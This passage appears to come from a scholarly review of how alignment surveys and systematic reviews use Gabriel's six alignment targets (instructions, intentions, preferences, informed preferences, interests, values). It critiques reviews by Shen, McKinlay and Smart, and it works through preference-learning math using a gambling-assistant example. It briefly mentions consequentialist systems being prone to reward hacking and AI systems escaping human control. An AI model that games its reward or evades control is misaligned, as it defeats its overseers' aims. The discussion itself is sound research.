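Wu and Bodhwani use "preferences" broadly, for political priorities, moral intuitions, cultural expectations and everyday judgements. The matrix includes only works that compare a model with judgements researchers have observed, such as survey answers, ratings or choices between responses, so it is limited to preferences that people have stated or revealed. This is a sensible requirement for an empirical field, but it can put several of Gabriel's targets in the same cell.

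Suppose researchers ask men in their forties whether they would tell an assistant to transfer money from joint savings for betting, whether they would still do so after seeing a record of their losses, and whether it is right to do so without asking the other account holder. Perhaps 60 percent say yes to the first question, 35 percent to the second and 15 percent to the third. A model could match all three figures, and each match would count as distributional pluralism for a subgroup. But the first question asks about an ordinary preference, the second about a better-informed preference and the third about a moral belief. An assistant that followed the majority would make the transfer only if it used the answers to the first question.

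The matrix can include informed preferences only to the extent that researchers inform people before asking them. Interests are even harder to include, because a survey can record what people believe is good for them, but a whole group can be wrong about that. Values fit better, because a survey can ask people about their moral beliefs. However, the matrix excludes work that steers a model by abstract values unless researchers also test the result against a real group.

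Wu and Bodhwani note that observed preferences have some faults as evidence of what people prefer, since engaging with a response does not necessarily mean endorsing it, and people can't choose a view that nobody offered them. Gabriel also objects that people may prefer something harmful or malicious. Better evidence would not remove that objection, because a model could reproduce a group's malice with perfect accuracy.

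They do not cite Gabriel's 2020 paper, and he appears in their references only as a co-author of later work on describing people's values. The typology is irrelevant to much of what they do, because one can check whether a model matches a group's answers without deciding whether it should act on them. They recommend that researchers keep descriptions of what people believe separate from decisions about how a system should use those beliefs. Gabriel's list concerns those decisions, mainly for one person and one agent. It covers little about whose preferences count, which the matrix adds. A complete statement of a pluralistic target would therefore need to specify both the group and the kind of preference.

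It would also need a rule for acting when people disagree. An assistant must either make the transfer or not, so it can't reproduce a 60 to 40 split as a model that answers questions can. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system has to choose an action. They distinguish several rules, including weighting views by how common they are, giving every perspective equal visibility, and protecting the worst-served group. They leave the choice of rule open but ask researchers to state which one they use.

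## Two systematic reviews: a full table and a new hierarchy

Two systematic reviews do discuss Gabriel's typology. Both report that researchers use "values", "preferences" and other terms for alignment targets interchangeably, and both draw on his typology to distinguish them. One includes a table of all six targets, while the other presents a hierarchy of three terms, only two of which are on his list.

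### A search through 34,213 papers

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, studied both how developers adapt AI to people and how people adapt to AI. (Hua Shen, the first author, is not the Shen of *Large Language Model Alignment*, the survey that adopted helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as its goals.) They collected 34,213 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024, from venues in machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction. Of these, 2,136 had a suitable keyword, such as "human" or "alignment", in the title or abstract. They then chose the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as which human values researchers have aligned models with. Hua Shen coded all 411, and twelve other researchers divided the same papers among themselves, so two people coded each paper.

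Shen and colleagues didn't derive their account of alignment targets from this search. They give it in a preliminary section on definitions, where they say they are drawing on philosophy and cite Gabriel and an earlier text by Stuart Russell. This part of the review therefore depends on their own judgement as much as any narrative survey does. The table appears in the third version of their preprint, dated 10 August 2024.

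### The table compared with its source

The definitions of the first five targets are Gabriel's, word for word. Most of the limitations are also his, slightly shortened. The row on instructions still begins "On a larger scale", although it omits his smaller example, a boat race.

| Target | Limitation given by Shen and colleagues | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Broad objectives are hard to specify, so the agent optimises a proxy | The danger of literal obedience |
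| Expressed intentions | They can be irrational, misinformed or harmful | They are incomplete, so a fast system will face choices they don't cover |
| Revealed preferences | People prefer things that harm them, have preferences about other people's conduct, and adapt to hardship | Many different preferences fit the same behaviour, and behaviour shows little about emergencies |
| Informed preferences | Researchers must filter the preferences they observe, so the approach is not strictly empirical | A rational and informed person can still want to do harm |
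| Interests | People aren't entitled to everything that is good for them, and their interests conflict | Whose interests count, and the role of interests as a limit on any acceptable AI |
| Values | Somebody must specify the values, and it is unclear who should choose them | Moral principles can combine the other targets |

Shen et al. report the typology much more fully than Ji et al., who name three targets and call them all intentions. Shen et al. list all six targets at the same level and give a reason for doubting each one.

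Their labels are less precise than their definitions. The main labels are "Intentions", "Preferences" and "Desires", with Gabriel's terms in brackets underneath. The first two are harmless abbreviations, but "Desires" is a misleading name for informed preferences, because a desire is normally something a person has now. The gambler who wrongly believes he is ahead desires to bet, but he may have no informed preference for it.

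The omission in the same row is more serious. Shen and colleagues keep only one of Gabriel's two main objections to informed preferences, the one about observing them, so better data on what people would want might seem to solve the problem. The row on intentions warns that people can intend harm, but the row on informed preferences has no such warning. A reader could conclude that people with full information would no longer want to harm others. Gabriel argues that they still might, and this is a main reason he goes on to consider interests.

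Shen and colleagues slightly change Gabriel's definition of values. Gabriel writes that the agent, meaning the AI system, does "what it morally ought to do", while Shen and colleagues write of AI systems doing "what people morally ought to do". These can differ because people and their assistants have different duties. Perhaps the man ought to tell his partner about his losses, but it doesn't follow that his assistant ought to tell the partner behind his back. The change is probably a slip, since nothing in the review depends on it.

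### What happens to the combination of targets

Shen and colleagues report that Gabriel considers values the best possible goal at the current stage of AI development. This is partly right, since he does favour moral principles, but largely because they can combine the other targets. Neither the table nor the text around it includes this principle-based combination, which is Gabriel's own proposal, so he appears to have simply chosen values and rejected the other five targets.

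Something like it appears much later in the review, without reference to him, when Shen and colleagues call for research on customising AI to users' values "while maintaining ethical principles". This is close to putting human direction inside a moral framework, except that they now call the direction "values" and the framework "principles".

Shen and colleagues also report Gabriel's view of how to choose the principles, but they word it differently. Gabriel wants to select principles in a way that is compatible with people holding different reasonable beliefs. Shen and colleagues describe selecting "the appropriate principles for compatible human groups", and credit this to a different paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Near the end, they cite Gabriel for the related idea that it is more realistic to select values compatible with specific societies or situations.

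Gabriel wants a method of choosing values that suits a world where people disagree, whereas Shen and colleagues want the values themselves to suit each group. A developer could meet their requirement by finding out what the gambler's society believes and building that into the assistant. If most people there think that either holder of a joint account may empty it, the assistant would send the money. Gabriel would ask whether the partner, who disagrees, could accept the way the rule was chosen. The later citation is therefore only partially supported. Shen and colleagues keep some of his concern with fairness, since they recommend pluralistic values and democratic methods for combining people's views.

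### From what is right to what motivates people

Shen and colleagues choose human values as their goal and specify which values they mean using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which Yao and colleagues also recommended. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable end states or ways of behaving that applies across situations and guides how people choose and how they judge actions, people and events. Shen and colleagues prefer this theory to the alternatives because it covers most cultures, works for groups as well as individuals, and is already familiar in research on language models.

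They then extracted every value studied in their collection of papers and fitted it into the theory, adding a category when a value didn't fit. The result has 69 example values in 12 "motivational" types. Equality and social justice fall under universalism, and honesty and loyalty under benevolence, but the list also includes authority and wealth, under power, and pleasure and self-indulgence, under hedonism.

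The word "values" means different things in the two tables. In Gabriel's typology, it refers to what is good or bad and what an agent ought to do about it, while Schwartz uses it for what people care about and how those concerns motivate them. In Schwartz's scheme, the Friday bet might express the man's attachment to stimulation and pleasure, and his partner's objection might express an attachment to security. A psychologist could measure how strongly each of them holds each value, which would help explain the quarrel but wouldn't establish whether the man may spend money that is half his partner's.

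One can defend the change using Gabriel's own text, since he accepts that designers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value. Schwartz's theory, which researchers have tested in many countries, is a sensible source of evidence about those beliefs. Some of his types also have obvious moral content.

The defence works for universalism and benevolence but hardly for Schwartz's other values. Gabriel means moral beliefs, and a person who cares a great deal about power need not believe that seeking it is right. Shen and colleagues run into this problem when they remark that some values, such as seeking power, may be undesirable in an AI system. They are surely correct, but Schwartz's theory doesn't justify the claim, because it includes power alongside equality. They need a moral standard to decide which motives a machine should serve, and the sixth target was supposed to provide one.

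Psychology adds an account of how one person's concerns fit together, which Gabriel's typology lacks. Schwartz holds that each person ranks values by importance and that trade-offs between them guide action. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should try to capture people's priorities among values as well as a list of them, and they warn that training on people's preferences may favour the majority's values. An assistant that knew how the man ranks security against excitement could predict much better which warnings he would welcome, but that ranking would still leave out his partner.

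Shen and colleagues broaden the meaning of "values" again by adding a group called "Desired Values for AI Tools", which covers usability and human-likeness and includes convenience, customisation and explainability. They also place accuracy and productivity under achievement, which for Schwartz is a person's motive to show competence. An accurate translation program has no such motive, and its user wants a good translation. "Human values" now includes moral ideals, personal motives and product qualities, so a study of how to make a chatbot more convenient counts as research on human values.

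Some of the goods that Gabriel lists under interests reappear here as example values, including health and family security. Shen and colleagues report that none of the papers they reviewed examined either value, although elsewhere they mention one on mental health. In Gabriel's sense, health is good for the man whether or not he cares about it, but in a list of motives it counts only to the extent that he or other people care.

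### How far the review uses the six targets

Shen and colleagues say their review covers all the alignment goals in the table. But in coding the papers, they recorded which human value each one studied, where applicable, and not which of the six targets it pursued, so they can't report how many of the 411 papers aim at instructions, intentions or interests. That count would have been the most direct use of the table, and probably the most informative.

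They also blur the distinctions when they describe how people convey their values to a system. They list explicit feedback, such as written principles, ratings and conversation, and implicit feedback, such as the options a user discards. They add simulated feedback for cases where real feedback is too expensive. They treat all three as ways of specifying human values. In the table's terms, however, a discarded option is evidence of a revealed preference. If the gambler dismisses a suggested monthly limit, he shows that he would rather not have one. Treating this as evidence of his values ignores the three objections in the row on preferences.

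One of those objections bears directly on the review's main thesis. Shen and colleagues argue that alignment runs in both directions, because people change as they use AI. They cite a study in which AI assistance changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing, which created new requirements for the next generation of assistants. Their table lists the objection that preferences are adaptive and so a poor guide to what people really want or deserve. If the assistant's Friday reminders have turned the man's occasional bet into a weekly habit, his satisfaction with them is weak evidence that they are good for him. The review's argument needs this objection, but Shen and colleagues mention it only in the table.

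The citation of Gabriel matters to the review's choice of goal but has little effect elsewhere. Without the material credited to Gabriel, the review would lose the table and most of its argument for choosing values as the goal. The rest of that argument is Russell's 2014 statement that an autonomous system should contribute to "the maximization of value for the humans". Russell means something different by value as a goal, since Gabriel does not want a system simply to maximise it. The four research questions, the scheme of motives and the coding of 411 papers do not depend on Gabriel.

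The review has since become a position paper, *Position* (2025), in which Shen, Knearem and colleagues argue that researchers should define alignment explicitly and reflect on it critically. They cite their review of over 400 papers as support. In the 2024 abstract they had promised to define the term themselves. That abstract also described ordinary alignment as ensuring that AI produces "the intended outcomes determined by humans", which is alignment with intentions. The 2025 abstract instead describes it as aligning AI with human values, which fits the goal they had chosen from the start.

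Neither abstract mentions the six targets, so anyone who cites the table should give the date and version. The link with psychology has lasted better. The outline of a 2025 tutorial on the framework at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the position paper, lists "Alignment goals, values, and psychometrics" as a single item. Psychometrics is the measurement of psychological traits.

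### A hierarchy of values, goals and preferences

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, asked what computer scientists mean by value alignment. They searched the Scopus database of academic literature for English-language papers published up to November 2023 and found 734. Screening left 128, and the reference lists of those papers led to 44 more. One coder read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172. A second screening removed 87, including papers on AI governance and papers about only one value, and the coder then analysed the remaining 85 in full.

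The coder started without categories and created them while reading. This method suits a field with no agreed theory, but the results depend heavily on the reader, and with only one coder, nobody can calculate how often a second would have agreed. McKinlay and colleagues acknowledge other limits, such as a Western perspective and the absence of many computer science conferences from Scopus. Gabriel's paper was among those coded and supplied the second-highest number of passages on designing value-aligned systems, so the review uses his work both as an authority and as evidence.

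McKinlay and colleagues observed that authors throughout this literature use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets for alignment. They note that two other papers observed the same thing, and they credit Gabriel with pointing out that the concepts are not equivalent. Shen and colleagues had already found a similar confusion in a collection of papers gathered differently, which makes the observation more credible. But neither group counted cases, and both had read Gabriel's paper, which would prompt anyone to look for the problem.

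McKinlay and colleagues' attribution to Gabriel is slightly imprecise. He contrasts desires, values and intentions, and he uses "goal" for whatever alignment aims at, so goals are not one of his targets. But he does separate preferences from values, so the claim they attribute to him is accurate in substance.

They then propose their own way of relating the three terms:

- Values are the most general and abstract. People draw on them to form goals and to evaluate possibilities.
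- Goals are what people pursue in a particular context for the sake of their values.
- Preferences are priorities between options or outcomes, based on a person's goals and values.

The man may value company. On Fridays, when his friends go to the races, this value becomes the goal of joining them, and so he prefers betting 500 to saving it. If his friends stopped going, an assistant given only his preference would keep placing bets, while one given the value behind it might suggest dinner with them. McKinlay and colleagues point out that the value behind a goal isn't always obvious from the goal, and they emphasise the step from value to goal, which they call contextualisation. They suggest that a care robot may need to act on different values with a patient than with a nurse or a relative, and to switch in the time it takes to move between rooms.

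The order is not entirely consistent. Preferences, at the bottom, can include priorities between the values at the top. After the list, McKinlay and colleagues write that "values serve as expressions of our goals", which reverses the relation they have just described. The three terms are probably best understood as one person's motives at different levels of detail.

### What the hierarchy can and can't express

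A system may have to miss one of Gabriel's targets to meet another. In the hierarchy, each level is derived from the one above, so a mismatch between what a person prefers and what they value looks like a translation error. McKinlay and colleagues mostly treat it that way. They explain that people struggle to put their values and preferences into words or numbers, and that developers can't easily turn a requirement like "drive safely and smoothly" into code. They found no research that explicitly tried to improve how people express such things, and they recommend it as an opportunity. The recommendation is useful, but Gabriel's main objections apply even when people express themselves perfectly.

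The hierarchy leaves out informed preferences, though one could partly reconstruct them from it. If the man values financial security and bets because he believes he is ahead, his goal rests on a false belief and fails to serve his own value. An assistant could point this out by appealing only to his own standards. McKinlay and colleagues don't take this step, though they come close with the example of someone who uses social media for entertainment and later decides to put their mental health first. They describe this as a change of goals over time, to which the recommender system must adjust. But many people have both wishes at once and keep clicking while wishing they would stop. Gabriel could say that such a person's revealed preferences conflict with their informed preferences, or with their interests. The hierarchy treats both wishes as preferences and asks only which has priority.

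In their review, McKinlay and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to estimate how users rank their values. Estimates based on both users' choices and the reasons they gave were only slightly better than estimates based on the reasons alone. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that the values behind people's choices may differ from the ones they report when asked to justify them. If so, an assistant would have to decide which values to follow, and the hierarchy has no rule for that.

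Interests are harder to recover, because they don't depend on a person's motives. McKinlay and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends harsher jail sentences for one group, which they say would be unacceptable because it severely harms the group's "values of justice and freedom". That seems a strange way to describe the wrong, because a prisoner who had never cared much for freedom would still be worse off for losing years of it, and the sentence would still be unjust. Gabriel could say that the system damages the prisoners' interests and violates their rights. McKinlay and colleagues have only values, goals and preferences to work with, so they have to describe the harm as damage to something the victims value.

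McKinlay and colleagues take their account of values from Schwartz, as the other review does. They describe values as drivers of human decisions and report that most of the papers they reviewed also rely on him. They find this understandable, since his theory has good empirical support and a structure that suits machines, but they consider other accounts of values under-explored.

McKinlay and colleagues, however, give the moral question more attention than Shen and colleagues do, because they discuss ethical theories separately. They compare consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, with deontology, which relies on duties and rights, and with virtue ethics, which asks what a good character would do. In practice, consequentialist systems are prone to reward hacking, rules can be rigid, and virtues are very difficult to implement. They nevertheless argue that designers should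 choose an ethical framework based on their aspirations rather than its convenience. They also endorse the suggestion that when a framework conflicts with a system's task, the designer should ask whether the task is worth pursuing. If an assistant can find no acceptable way to bet the joint savings, the order itself may be bad, however well the assistant understands the man's motives.

### Why the citation is substantive without the list

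McKinlay and colleagues cite Gabriel about ten times, and several of their arguments depend on his work. Their hierarchy starts from his premise that the terms differ. Without it, they would have reported only that authors use three words for one thing, and a reader could reply that the words are synonyms. They built the hierarchy themselves and could have argued for the premise without him, but they rely on his argument for it, so the citation passes the deletion test.

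They also use Gabriel's claim that no single moral theory is likely to capture the whole truth about morality, so they consider systems that combine several theories. They repeat a warning against picking attractive features from each theory without asking how the features fit together. They also suggest that a system should be able to examine its beliefs about how values are realised and allow for uncertainty. They infer this from Gabriel's remark that designers can align AI only with beliefs about value. He was writing about people's moral beliefs, so the inference goes beyond his text, but it is reasonable.

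McKinlay and colleagues use Gabriel less well when they discuss the division of alignment into technical and normative problems. They cite him, with others, for the division, and then object that it hides how the two problems interact. Readers may take this as a criticism of Gabriel, but the first of the three propositions he defends is that they do interact. McKinlay and colleagues quote other authors to support this point when they could have quoted him.

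The review by Shen and colleagues is still the better source for a reader who wants to learn the six targets. They offer their table as a resource for practitioners, and it can serve as one even though they hardly use it themselves. Someone could use its six rows to code the 411 papers again. Nobody could do this with the review by McKinlay and colleagues, because they never mention that a system might aim at what a person would want if informed, or at what is good for that person.

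Shen and colleagues name far more of the targets than McKinlay and colleagues do, but rely less on Gabriel in their argument. Despite these differences, both groups took their working account of values from Schwartz, after crediting Gabriel with showing that the targets are distinct.

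## How often alignment papers define values, and why preferences dominate

Both systematic reviews reported that alignment researchers use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably, but neither counted how often. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They concluded that 79 percent neither define nor describe values, and that 82 percent use preferences in place of values. These papers are mostly the research that surveys summarise, not surveys themselves, so they can help explain why surveys so often omit informed preferences and interests.

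### Choosing and coding the papers

Smart and colleagues started from four "seed" papers, each with more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017)
- *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the source of the HHH goals
- *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)
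- *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT

They used Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific literature, to collect 576 papers on value alignment that cite the seed papers. They ranked these by citation count, which they call a weak proxy for quality and impact. As they read, they discarded papers that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, which left 94.

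They then answered 13 questions about each paper. Each question had two possible answers, plus "not applicable" for unclear cases. The questions included whether the paper defines or describes value, whether it considers values measurable, and whether it treats values as revealed preferences, measured from people's decisions, or as prescribed principles, such as truth or human rights. Two of the co-authors read each paper and discussed many of their disagreements, but didn't resolve all of them.

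| Finding | Share | Raw agreement on the question | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Names no specific group whose values count | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |

Only 9 percent treat principles as the basis of values.

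Some researchers leave values undefined deliberately, not because they confuse them with preferences. The InstructGPT team wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with any broader notion of human values. Another team made the debatable assumption that nobody needs to solve the philosophical questions about values before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe.

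### How reliable the figures are

The choice of seed papers favours preferences. All four come from the line of work that produced RLHF, and papers that cite them are likely to use or discuss RLHF. Research on well-being could enter the sample only if it cited a seed paper. Smart and colleagues concede that the 87 percent for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because maximising a reward is part of RLHF. The 82 percent for preferences is similarly unsurprising, and is best read as a figure for highly cited work in the RLHF tradition.

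Smart and colleagues kept only papers in which values were a central concern, and most of these still didn't define the term. A random sample of RLHF papers would probably define values even less often.

Smart and colleagues report average agreement between annotators of about 85 percent, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70. On whether a paper defines value, the annotators gave the same answer 75 percent of the time, yet kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.22. Kappa is low because "no" is such a common answer. Two people who each say "no" to 79 percent of papers at random will agree on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67 percent, of them. The annotators exceeded this by 8 percentage points out of a possible 33, which gives a kappa of about 0.25. The published 0.22 is an average over four pairs of annotators.

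It is also unclear what total the percentages are based on. Smart and colleagues report that 29 of the 94 papers state how many people rated the model's outputs, and that 77 percent of the papers with human raters do not. If those 29 papers were the other 23 percent, there would have to be 126 papers with human raters, more than the 94 surveyed. Their charts probably pool the answers of all annotators, so some figures are shares of answers rather than papers.

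If the 79 percent is a share of answers, both annotators found no definition in an estimated two thirds of the papers, both found one in about 9 percent, and they disagreed about the remaining quarter. So most of the papers don't define values, even if we count only those where both annotators found no definition. But where at least one annotator found a definition, both did only about a quarter of the time. "Define or describe" is a loose test, and one reader may accept a list such as HHH as a description of values while another does not.

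The annotators agreed more on the question about preferences and principles, with a kappa of 0.47. But they were not neutral. They wrote the questions as well as answering them, and one of their starting points was *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticises what it calls the "preferentist" approach. They added the question about definitions after a first reading suggested that definitions were rare. The second annotator was from the same team, so including them did little to guard against shared expectations.

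The sample includes a few surveys, among them *Large Language Model Alignment*, but Smart and colleagues give no separate figures for them. Their percentages describe the research available for surveys to summarise, and can't show whether surveys summarise it well.

### A choice of two answers, and five citations of Gabriel

The question about preferences and principles has no option for informed preferences or interests, the two targets that surveys tend to drop. If a team had trained an assistant on what gamblers choose after seeing a record of their losses, the annotators would have had to label the paper revealed preferences, principles, or "not applicable". They would have had the same choices for a paper on what is objectively good for gamblers. Revealed preferences and principles account for 91 percent of the answers. The rest could include work on the two missing targets, but more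 likely those papers say too little to classify. The review therefore can't show how many of the 94 papers, if any, pursued informed preferences or interests.

Six possible answers were available, because Smart and colleagues cite Gabriel's 2020 paper. They cite it five times and never for the typology.

The paper's introduction cites Gabriel and three other works for the belief that aligning AI with human values can avert catastrophes in which systems escape human control. Gabriel partially supports this claim. He warns that a powerful optimiser pursuing something people don't want could have serious consequences for the world, but he separates safety from alignment and says that a system could be safe and reliable yet far from what is best.

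They next cite Gabriel alone for the statement that alignment research leaves moral values undefined or under-specified. This is fair, because he observes that "value" can be a placeholder for many things. But the sentence could mislead a reader into thinking he offers no definition, although he does.

The third citation slightly changes Gabriel's meaning. Smart and colleagues describe the preferentist approach as turning people's preferences into data that provide "aggregate guidance about preferred outcomes". Gabriel writes that learning from large datasets could provide guidance about people's preferred outcomes "or beliefs concerning good conduct". Omitting those last words turns a technique that might learn moral beliefs into one that learns only preferences. Gabriel also presents it as one of several possible techniques. The claim that it dominates the field comes from *Beyond Preferences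 in AI Alignment*, which Smart and colleagues cite alongside him.

The last two citations of Gabriel concern economics. Smart and colleagues cite him, among others, when they write that a commitment to rational choice theory limits how well AI can align with diverse cultural values, and that economic theory was the field's almost unquestioned ideal until recently. Gabriel does think the methods used to build agents may influence which values can be encoded. He also notes that "some" researchers include maximising expected utility in their definition of an ideal agent, and he calls it somewhat dubious to assume that well-being comes from satisfying preferences. These remarks better support a worry about maximisation than a claim about cultures or the whole field. However, the last citation may be meant to name the critics who ended the consensus, in which case it is accurate.

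Four of the review's five citations of Gabriel also cite other works, and removing him from all five would leave the 13 questions and the results unchanged. Judged by how the review uses them, the citations are mostly ceremonial, even though the review asks the question Gabriel wrote his typology to clarify.

### Automatic counts of how papers cite

Gabriel's paper has been cited too many times for anyone to read every citation, but software can sort citations by purpose. *Know Your Citations Better with Citation Context Analysis*, a library guide from the University of Hong Kong, names Semantic Scholar and scite as the two main systems that do this. Semantic Scholar sorts citations into background, methods and results. No published analysis seems to show how the citations of Gabriel's paper divide among these classes, and the method's limits would make such a count hard to use.

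The Allen Institute for AI, which runs Semantic Scholar, built a classifier with nearly the same three classes, though the site may use a different model. Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*. They trained it on thousands of citations in computer science and medicine that paid online workers had labelled. It classifies each citation using the surrounding text. During training it also learned to predict which section a citation comes from and whether a sentence needs a citation, since both are clues to a citation's purpose.

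The classifier scored 84.0 out of 100 on F1 on a test set labelled by an expert. F1 falls when a classifier misses members of a class or includes items that don't belong. Judging from its results for the three classes, it got about one citation in seven wrong. Its most frequent error was wrongly choosing "background", the most common class, which makes up 58 percent of the data.

When the cited work is philosophy, the classifier's categories are a bigger problem than its errors. Cohan and colleagues deliberately merged citations of work that motivates a paper, or that the paper extends, into the "background" category. That category would probably include both McKinlay and colleagues' citation of Gabriel for the premise of their hierarchy and Yao and colleagues' passing mention of him. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would therefore not separate substantive from ceremonial use.

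Finer citation classes exist, but software identifies them poorly. Cohan and colleagues also tested their method on an older dataset with six classes, including one for citations that motivate the citing work. Their classifier found two of the seven such citations in the test set.

Semantic Scholar also flags "highly influential" citations, which are a closer measure of whether a paper uses the work it cites. In the Hong Kong guide's example, 1,051 of a paper's 18,493 citations had the flag. Counting flagged citations of Gabriel's paper would still not separate surveys that use his six targets from those that use his distinction between technical and normative problems.

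### What preference data record

The 82 percent matters for the missing targets because of what developers collect when preferences stand in for values. Typically a model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. Developers then assume that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer a over answer b is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

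The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as a's score rises further above the other.

The formula is a special case of a model of choice that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls Boltzmann rationality. In that model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. With two options, β = 1 and r in place of U, the model reduces to the formula above.

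An assistant could respond in two ways to the request from the man who bets every Friday and wrongly believes he is ahead. In answer a, it sends the 500 with a cheerful message. In answer b, it first tells him that he is 20,000 behind and asks whether he wants to go on. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the formula gives a probability of σ(1), or 73 percent, that a rater will choose a.

In training, developers infer scores from choices. Suppose 100 men who share his mistake compare the two answers, and 80 choose a. The gap in scores that best fits these choices is the logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39 in favour of a. Suppose the same men see their bank statements first, and only 30 choose a. The gap becomes the logarithm of 30/70, about −0.85, and a model trained on these choices would tell the man about his losses. But the dataset contains only the first set of choices, and developers can't calculate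 the second result from it.

More raters would not help either. The formula treats departures from a person's real preference as random noise, which averages out over many choices, but a false belief that everyone shares pushes every choice the same way. With 10,000 men instead of 100, developers would only get a more precise estimate of the same gap, 1.39.

People's interests are even harder to infer from preference data. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of −8 and −9. Knowing that people like one answer better doesn't tell us whether either answer is good for anyone. Smart and colleagues add that many preference datasets contain largely nonsensical conversations, in which raters pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers.

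The choices also tend to come from few people. Smart and colleagues found that most teams that reported how many raters they used had fewer than 100, though one had 13,000. Other teams replaced raters with language models because people are slow, expensive or unreliable. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, needs no separate reward model but learns from the same kind of comparisons.

These problems come from the data rather than the formula. Developers could fit the same equation to choices that raters made after seeing the bank statements, or to debt counsellors' judgements of which answer would leave the man better off. The first dataset would be evidence of informed preferences, and the second would be evidence of interests, at least as counsellors see them. Both would cost more to collect, and the second would need counsellors who agree on what is good for the man.

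### Why surveys drop two of the targets

Lack of space may explain why a survey omits Gabriel's objections, but it is the weakest explanation for omitting the names of some targets. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* names all six targets in one sentence, and adding "informed preferences" and "interests" to a shorter list takes three words.

Copying is more plausible because Gabriel and Ghazavi's chapter already had a short list of instructions, intentions and preferences. Ji and his co-authors cite that chapter and name three similar targets, but they use the 2020 paper's terms "expressed intentions" and "revealed preferences", so they had probably seen the longer list or something derived from it. They also mistakenly treat all the targets as kinds of intention. Repeating that mistake would suggest that a later survey had copied theirs, but Yao and colleagues and the two systematic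 reviews do not repeat it. Yao and colleagues also leave out intentions, which they would have kept if they had copied the chapter.

Researchers may instead doubt that anyone can measure the two targets, and Gabriel's remarks on how hard they are to observe give that doubt some support. Of the 94 papers in the sample, 90 percent treat values as measurable, so a target that is hard to measure would not have fit their approach.

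Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason surveys keep values and drop interests, because values are no easier to measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that it is unclear how to make "values" precise enough for a machine, and that one prominent solution is to define them as preferences. Researchers could have done the same with interests, as economists have long done when they assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. The name of the field probably helped keep values in, since a survey of "value alignment" can hardly leave them out, however it defines them. Shen and colleagues also keep informed preferences in their table of all six targets, even though they report the problem of observing them.

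The best-supported explanation is that surveys describe existing research, which mostly records choices. The evidence comes from two texts whose writers knew all six targets. Gabriel wrote the full list in 2020 but gave the short one a year later, when he was describing what AI researchers proposed. Shen and colleagues print the full table, but their examples of goals that alignment research has introduced are intentions, preferences, instructions and values. Both texts omit informed preferences and interests when the subject changes from possible targets to actual research, and neither ignorance nor a shortage of space can explain the omission.

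The measurement problem may still influence which methods developers choose, and therefore what surveys cover. If developers avoid informed preferences because the data are hard to get, surveys of their methods will contain nothing on that target. The two explanations would then describe one process, and the surveys alone can't show how much each contributes.

Even so, this explanation is incomplete. Only 9 percent of the 94 papers base values on principles, so a survey that followed the research would give principles little room, yet Yao and colleagues make values their highest level. The explanation also doesn't show why they have no level for intentions. Nor does it excuse a survey that reports Gabriel's list, as Ji and colleagues do, because that list includes the two targets whether or not anyone has trained a model on them.
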